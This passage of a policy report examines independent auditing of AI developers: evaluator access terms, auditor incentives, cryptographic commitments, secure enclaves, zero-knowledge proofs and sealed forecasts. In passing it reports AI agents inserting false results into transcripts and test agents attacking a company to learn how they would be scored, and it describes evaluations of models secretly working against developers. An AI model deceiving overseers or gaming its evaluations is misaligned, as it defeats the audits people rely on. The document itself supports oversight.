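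METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest tier, although public summaries are particularly hard to check in its field.

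OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with selected models and staff |
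| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, which is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

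NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restricted than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. According to thezvi, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. An assessor could therefore find that a model was deceptive without learning that managers had ignored a warning about it.

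OpenAI presents these projects as a first phase, so the access may improve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

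The White House accord signed on 29 September is a separate promise, but in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor that checks both, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Crowell & Moring says that it is one page long.

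On 3 December the White House said that the six signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to CNA, they will also set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. No deadline was announced for publishing an audit. Illinois will require developers to publish audit reports, with redactions, from 2028, but under the accord a company could keep its auditor's whole report private.

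### Who pays, who chooses and who controls publication

An auditor that hopes to be hired again has an incentive to stay silent about a problem if:

chance that honesty loses the client × value of future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing them by 40 percentage points. Reporting a problem honestly would then cost the auditor $8 million on average. If a hidden problem had a 5% chance of becoming public, and exposure would cost the auditor $60 million, staying silent would cost only $3 million on average. A body that inspected auditors' work could raise the chance of exposure to 15%, and silence would then cost $9 million, more than an honest report would. Alternatively, a regulator could appoint auditors for fixed terms, so that the developer couldn't dismiss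 them for a harsh report.

Financial auditing has had similar problems for decades. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

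The evidence that fees corrupt financial auditors is mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between auditors being paid for other services and their willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail. Auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage may have offset the influence of the fees. AI auditors face less of this pressure, because investors can see when a company goes bankrupt but may never learn that an auditor missed a dangerous capability.

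An experiment in environmental auditing provides clearer evidence about the choice of auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay the auditors from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. AI tests are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions.

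Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire may also be awkward. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

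METR didn't take payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Even so, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They said they still stood by their conclusions. This suggests that paying auditors from a public fund would not make them fully independent if developers could still choose which auditors to let in.

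Control over publication is easier to fix in a contract. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company withhold a trade secret, but not conceal that it has withheld something. If a weaker agreement lets the company approve the whole text, a favourable report is hard to interpret, because the company might have blocked an unfavourable one. An evaluator can reduce this problem by announcing the scope and expected date of its report before starting work, which works like a register of planned tests.

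Somebody also needs to check the auditors in this new market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will do this under the White House accord. She runs a company that sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter accreditation, but experience in financial auditing supports her concern. In 2024, the accounting board's inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 39% of the audits examined. The inspectors choose many risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Without such inspections, the public wouldn't know about most of these faults. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

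### Fixing a document with a commitment

Cryptography can remove the need to trust that nobody changed a document after the fact. In a cryptographic commitment, the owner of a secret file runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The owner publishes the code first and the file later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

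The owner has to add a long random number to the file before calculating the code. If the file contained only a whole-number forecast from 0% to 100%, an outsider could calculate all 101 possible codes and see which one matched. With a long enough random number, there are too many possibilities to try.

A tester could use this method to show that it wrote its questions and chose its threshold before it saw a model's results. It could also reveal only some of the questions. Suppose it has 1,024 questions. It calculates a code for each one, combines the codes in pairs to make 512 new codes, and continues until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular question was in the set, it reveals that question, its random number and ten intermediate codes, while keeping the other 1,023 questions secret.

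Developers could commit to the paragraphs of a risk report in the same way. Readers of a redacted version could then confirm that every visible paragraph was in the version METR reviewed. This would remove the doubt about wording that METR left open in its 2026 reviews.

A commitment doesn't show that a document was true when its owner wrote it. If OpenAI had committed to its agents' transcripts every hour in July, investigators could have ruled out later editing, but the false results that agents had already inserted would have remained. An owner can also commit to several versions and reveal only the best one. An agency that predicted ten yes-or-no events could commit to 1,024 files, one for each possible combination of outcomes, and later open the one that was completely right. The agency should therefore have to register exactly one commitment for each set of forecasts, with a fixed date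 for opening it.

### Running a private test in a secure enclave

A developer may not want to give its model to a tester, and the tester may not want to show its questions to the developer. They can keep both private by running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read them.

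The two sides first agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave loads the program, computes its hash, and signs the hash with a key built into the processor. The developer and the tester each check the signature and the hash. If both are correct, the developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions, along with the keys to decrypt them inside the enclave. The program runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the question set, and releases nothing else.

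*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran common safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The extra computing cost can be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) benchmarked Nvidia's H100 processors and found that the protected mode slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and hardly slowed large models at all. At 7%, a test that normally uses $2,000 of computing would cost about $140 more. Preparing the program and checking it for leaks would probably cost much more.

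A signed score shows that a particular program tested a particular file. It doesn't show that customers use the same model, unless the developer also proves that the codes match. It also doesn't show that the test is good, and like any score on its own, it leaves out refusals and crashed tools. The agreed program could also report the number of refusals and errors, or let a cleared reviewer read a random sample of transcripts.

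Enclaves also depend on the security of the processor. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They built the device for less than $1,000 and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign results. The attack requires physical access to the computer, and a developer has that access if it runs the test in its own data centre. The two sides would be safer using a computer in a building that neither controls.

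### Proving a result without revealing the inputs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs or needing special hardware. For example, a developer could prove that the model it committed to in March gave a certain answer to a regulator's question, while keeping the model secret.

The developer runs the model and records every multiplication and addition. Software then turns the record into polynomials (formulas such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1) that satisfy certain equations only if every step was correct. The regulator, or a hash function used in its place, picks a random value of *x*, and the developer has to show that the equations hold there. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than one million values of *x*. If the regulator picks from 2¹²⁸ values, a false record has less than a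 1 in 10³² chance of passing one such check. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that its answers reveal nothing about the model.

Producing such a proof takes far longer than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it was easy to send. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took under 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

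Proofs for the 400 attempts in the invented cyber test would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each, even if every attempt were a single run of the 13-billion-parameter model. An agent attacking a network may need hundreds of runs per attempt, and the leading models are probably much larger. Full proofs of such tests therefore take too long at present, but proofs are already practical for smaller calculations, such as adding up committed scores or checking that the total is below a committed threshold.

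The proof also says nothing about whether the inputs were right. A developer could correctly prove that its model failed 40 badly designed tasks.

### A sealed forecast, opened a year later

These methods could help outsiders judge an agency that keeps its risk models secret. In an invented example, an agency writes down five forecasts for 2027 that January, with exact rules for deciding whether each event happened. It publishes a code that commits it to the file's contents. In January 2028, it gives the file to a panel whose members have security clearance. The panel checks that the file matches the code, decides which events happened, and calculates a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

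| Secret forecast for 2027 | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an exploit written by AI against a hospital | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An open-weight model reaches the agency's cyber threshold | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Somebody steals the weights of a leading model | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Police find that a model helped plan a biological attack | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
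| AI agents cause over $100 million of damage | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 0.7825, so the score is about 0.157, and the panel publishes only that number. The public can check that the agency published its code a year earlier, but it has to take the panel's word that the file matched that code and that the panel judged the outcomes fairly. If the panel published a separate commitment to the outcomes, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the score followed from the two sealed files. The public would then have to trust only the panel's judgement of the outcomes.

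The agency could still get a good score by choosing easy questions. If it added forecasts of 5% for 95 very unlikely events, and none of them happened, its score would improve to about 0.01, but it would be no better at forecasting the five events that matter. The panel should therefore make its own forecasts at the start of the year, or ask other cleared experts for theirs, and publish how much better or worse the agency did by comparison.

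Five forecasts are also too few to distinguish a better forecaster from a worse one. Suppose the true chance of each event is 10%, and one agency says 10% while another says 20%. The first agency's score is better by an average of only 0.01 per forecast, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The average advantage would be twice its standard error only after roughly 144 independent forecasts. A panel could collect that many over several years if the agency also forecast smaller events, such as the results of particular tests.

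An agency may also get a worse score because its warning worked. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a hospital attack, warns the hospitals and prevents the attack, it receives a squared error of 0.36. The agency could avoid this by making two forecasts, one assuming nobody acts on its warning and one assuming somebody does. The panel could score only the forecast whose condition was met, so the agency's effectiveness would remain uncertain.

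The biggest gap is that a score covers only the risks the agency thought of. Before July 2026, an agency might have modelled criminals and hostile states that use AI, but not hundreds of test agents that attack a company to learn how a program will score them. The agency could have forecast every human attack accurately and received an excellent score for the year. British officials made a similar mistake before Covid-19 by preparing mainly for influenza.

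The panel could look for such gaps by listing the year's serious AI incidents and counting how many the agency's forecasts had covered. If they had covered eight of eleven, the panel could publish those two numbers without naming the incidents. Outside researchers could also submit questions at the start of the year, and the agency would have to include a forecast for each in its sealed file. Both the score and the count would still miss any risk that nobody had imagined and that hadn't yet caused an incident.
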